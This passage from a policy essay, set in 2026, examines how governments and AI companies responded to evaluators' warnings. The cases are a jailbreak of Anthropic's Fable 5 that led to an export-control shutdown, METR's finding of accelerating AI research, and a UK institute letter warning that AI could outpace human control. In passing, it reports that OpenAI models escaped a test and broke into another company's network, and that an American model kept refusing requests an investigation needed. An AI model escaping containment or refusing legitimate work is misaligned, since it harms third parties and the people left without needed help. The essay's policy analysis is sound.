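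But under Article 90, the Commission "may" use these powers after an alert. It has to inform a board of member states' representatives, and it can still decide to do nothing. The panel is therefore in almost the opposite position to the NTSB, which has a right to a reasoned reply but cannot overcome a refusal. The panel advises an office that can force a company to change its product but is free to decide whether to try.

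### Who controls the institutes

Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director of the American centre in April 2026 and held the post for four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the centre's parent institute has also been its acting director. The centre began as an institute that came from a 2023 executive order, so it lacks the statutory protection that the reactor committee has.

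The centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the AP, on condition of anonymity, that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Supporters say this could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since a warning that goes straight to the White House is less likely to lose its caveats than one that passes through a department. Critics expect the White House to use the arrangement to influence the centre's findings. Both could happen, and with the public reports halted, outsiders would have little chance of noticing such influence.

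The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, although most of the leading developers are American. If eight times the money paid for eight times as many tests, the testers' chance of catching the rare dangerous behaviour within 30 days in the earlier example would rise from 26% to 91%. The number of tests rarely rises in proportion to the money, but the calculation shows how much a small budget can limit a short review. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, but this doesn't prove that it would accept a bad result, since a good result from a respected government tester would reassure its customers.

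Britain's institute has more money and, so far, steadier leadership. Its directors can also write directly to the prime minister. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell sent him *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 29 November, and Downing Street published it the next day. But ministers control only part of what the institute needs. For at least 17 days that autumn, the White House had more influence than the British government over which models the institute's scientists could test.

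## What has been done with evaluators' warnings about AI

People who test advanced AI models raise two sorts of concern. Some are about flaws the developer can repair, such as a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards, and developers have repaired such flaws within weeks. Others are about the pace of development, and acting on them would mean delaying a model or holding back work on the next one. These have so far led mostly to announcements and plans, even when a prime minister received them in writing.

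### Flaws found before release

Britain's AI Security Institute is best known for finding dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri take that figure from the annual report of the government department that housed the institute. It includes flaws whether or not they were repaired, so it doesn't show how often developers acted on the institute's findings. Outsiders also can't tell how serious the flaws were.

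Developers probably fixed many of the flaws that evaluators reported, because warnings that come before release are easy to act on. The company can fix the flaw without a recall or a public explanation, and it avoids the embarrassment of a customer finding it first.

The institute's share of the credit is harder to judge, because it rarely tests alone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the British institute, several private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026. If one group had missed a weakness, another might have reported it soon afterwards. This overlap makes the model safer, but it also means that a fix to a weakness the institute reported doesn't prove the company needed the institute to find it.

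### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 is also the clearest case of a government stopping an AI model. Anthropic released it on 9 June with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners could use it to defend computer systems.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. The order used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may sell abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

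According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service offers Anthropic's models. No government institute had raised the alarm. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government and institute testers who had worked on the safeguards before the launch had not found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and the Amazon method wasn't universal either.

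Anthropic objected that the finding was too narrow to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. When it repeated the Amazon test on other models, all of them, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no new capability and should barely have changed estimates of the danger. But Anthropic ran these tests itself while it was losing business, and the government's order gave no details of its evidence.

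A senior administration official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in how it dealt with the vulnerabilities and said that its reaction to officials' concerns had led to the export controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The refusal may have mattered as much to officials as the jailbreak did.

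The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers from the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, including the ones in place when the department shut down the model.

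A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts can still fail against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help in an attack, and that it monitors users for misuse.

The repair also had a drawback, because the new classifier blocks more harmless programming requests. In a letter to the administration, five senators described how such caution can cause problems (U.S. Senate, 2026). In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network. That company had to investigate with a Chinese model, because an American one kept refusing requests the investigation required.

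The flaw is considered to have been repaired within 18 days, thanks to the Amazon researchers who found it and a department that could switch the product off. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

The senators mention a second restriction, on 26 June, when OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. They don't say what prompted it, so it can't be attributed to a finding by the American centre. Another possible case comes from the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten. According to a summary of *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026), Anthropic postponed its next model for safety reasons. The summary doesn't connect the decision with any evaluator. None of these cases shows a government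 institute's finding delaying or stopping a release.

The senators also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk. Anthropic has begun drafting an answer with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
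- how little effort it needs
- how easily others could discover it

The first point matches the argument Anthropic made in June, and on its own test results the Amazon finding would score low. A common scale would be better than an unexplained order, but it would determine whether the products of the companies drafting it stay on sale.

### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research.

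The estimate mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought METR's results showed that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report.

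On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

The change came five days after the report, so the report likely had some influence. However, Anthropic had already said it was close to the threshold, and it did not cite METR's measurement as the reason for the change. That was defensible, since METR's best estimate was almost exactly at the threshold and the range extended well below it. The report probably made it hard for Anthropic to keep saying "imminently" for much longer. But a company can declare a threshold met without slowing any of its work.

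Anthropic may not have minded the finding much either. In the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. The promise of AI that speeds up its own development helps attract investors. Anthropic also blacked out the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help other developers. That concern is plausible, but readers cannot check the estimate without the evidence. A finding that cost Anthropic money would show METR's independence more clearly.

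### The letter to the prime minister

Britain's institute raised its own concern about pace in its 29 November letter to Andy Burnham. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

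In *Burnham*, Self (2026) quotes De Zoete and Burnikell's main conclusion. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, with potentially significant harm. They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only once it was under way.

That last point matters for deciding when to act, because a government that waits for proof may get it too late to use. But none of the quoted passages gives a numerical probability, so a minister has no figure to compare with a threshold for acting.

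The wording of this warning was passed on more faithfully than the caveat about BSE. De Zoete and Burnikell had put the danger and their doubt about it in the same sentence, which Burnham read in full to a committee of MPs on 30 November. But in his own summary he said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", whereas the directors had written of something that could happen. He made his advisers sound more certain than they were, while British ministers in 1989 had made theirs sound more reassuring.

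He asked the institute to publish the letter, and it appeared that afternoon. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the rest of his response:

- **An international agreement.** Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. It will seek a "Manchester Compact" built on human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse.
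- **Proposed standards.** The institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.
- **A Cabinet committee on AI**, which Burnham will chair.
- **Requests to companies.** He asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models.

The government also pointed to £500 million for testing AI models, cyber defence and protecting public services, but that money was already in the Budget. Burnham spoke with Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the date on the letter. He had also been hearing from the institute for some days, so de Zoete and Burnikell may have put in writing what they had already told him. A few days earlier, a cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had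 assisted it. He would probably have spoken about AI that week without the letter, though perhaps not about the risk that it might escape human control.

Britain will not pass a dedicated AI law soon. It wants international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Less than two weeks before the letter, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's protection against AI risks in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of a legal right to examine models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, mandatory reporting of incidents, and a power to stop. Burnham's compact would ask other countries to accept versions of several measures the MPs wanted in British law.

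There is a reasonable argument for this order, since most of the leading developers are American and a British law can't do much about how they train models in California. Still, Parliament could require companies to report incidents in Britain without waiting for a summit. If Smith is right about the clause the government added to its cyber security bill in October, ministers may soon have the power to test models too.

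By the institute's own argument, waiting is harmful. G20 leaders will not meet under the British presidency until November 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If other developers moved at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, the year before the summit would bring as much progress as two years used to.

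It is too early to judge the response, and there is little to judge it against. In the passages quoted by Reuters and Politics.co.uk, de Zoete and Burnikell describe a danger but do not ask for a particular measure, so a government can treat almost any action as an answer to their warnings.

### What the earlier cases would predict

In the historical comparison, most warnings that succeeded quickly had a specific and affordable remedy. The AI cases so far fit this pattern.

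| Warning | Specific remedy | Cost of heeding it | Ally able to block | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws the UK institute found before release | Yes | Low | No | Repairs likely, but without a public count |
| Jailbreak of Fable 5, reported by Amazon | Yes | Low for the repair, high for the stop | Commerce Department | Repaired within 18 days |
| METR on the pace of Anthropic's research | Not to slow down | Low to admit, high to act on | No | Company says it has met its threshold |
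| UK institute's letter | None in the quoted passages | High, if it means restraint | No | Letter published, international agreement planned |

Four rows are too few to prove much, and the entries in the cost column are as debatable as those for the older cases. But the rows suggest that developers will keep repairing flaws, because doing so is cheap and protects their products, and that governments will readily set up committees and agree on principles. A request to delay a valuable model looks more like the warnings about ADS-B In and train control.

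The letter has some advantages over those. It is public, it reached the person in charge without passing through a department, and it followed an attack that people had noticed. But it arrived late by Collingridge's standard. Developers are already using AI to build the next models, and the most valuable companies in the field have promised investors growth. Burnham can't block their work because he doesn't govern the countries where most of it happens. The American government can, and did in June, but over one jailbreak rather than the pace of research.

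The institute could improve the chances that ministers act on its next warning by including a specific remedy for them to accept or refuse. It might name a measurement, such as METR's, and the level at which it would want developers to pause a particular kind of work until outsiders had checked it.

### The argument for working quietly

Some of the best evidence for the institutes comes from work that outsiders never see. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, decided to create Britain's institute after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2023. Companies then voluntarily let it test their unreleased models, and it would probably have lost some of that access if it had campaigned against releases.

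The stop in June can support the same view. Anthropic said it was willing to fix the jailbreak, and a private report might have led to the same classifier without cutting off every user for more than two weeks. But officials seem to have tried something quieter first, if the reports that they asked Anthropic to withdraw the model are correct.

Goodwill did not last either. Anthropic's refusal to submit its latest model to the British institute was public by 9 September, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), 32 days before the newspaper report that access would resume. A few months after the American government shut down Anthropic's models, the company was giving that government more access and the friendlier British one less. The White House's request to put American testers first may explain much of this, but if so, pressure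 from Washington counted for more than the British institute's good relations with the company.

Working quietly also makes the institute harder for Parliament to question. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked to meet the institute in July and waited almost two months for an answer, and that the institute then offered a date when members would be away at party conferences. Another committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked the government that month whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's models had broken out of their test. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also objected that a former AI adviser to the prime minister was taking a lobbying job at Anthropic while chairing a public research agency. Close relations with developers give the government access and expertise, but also reasons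 not to offend them.

De Zoete and Burnikell sent their November letter directly to Burnham, who chose to make it public. A prime minister who disliked the message could have kept it private, leaving the institute to decide whether to publish it against his wishes.

Contacting a developer privately works best for problems it can fix alone. It does much less for warnings about the pace of development, because a company that slows down by itself may lose ground to its competitors. In September, Amodei called on governments to pace the whole field, which private contact with Anthropic would not have achieved.
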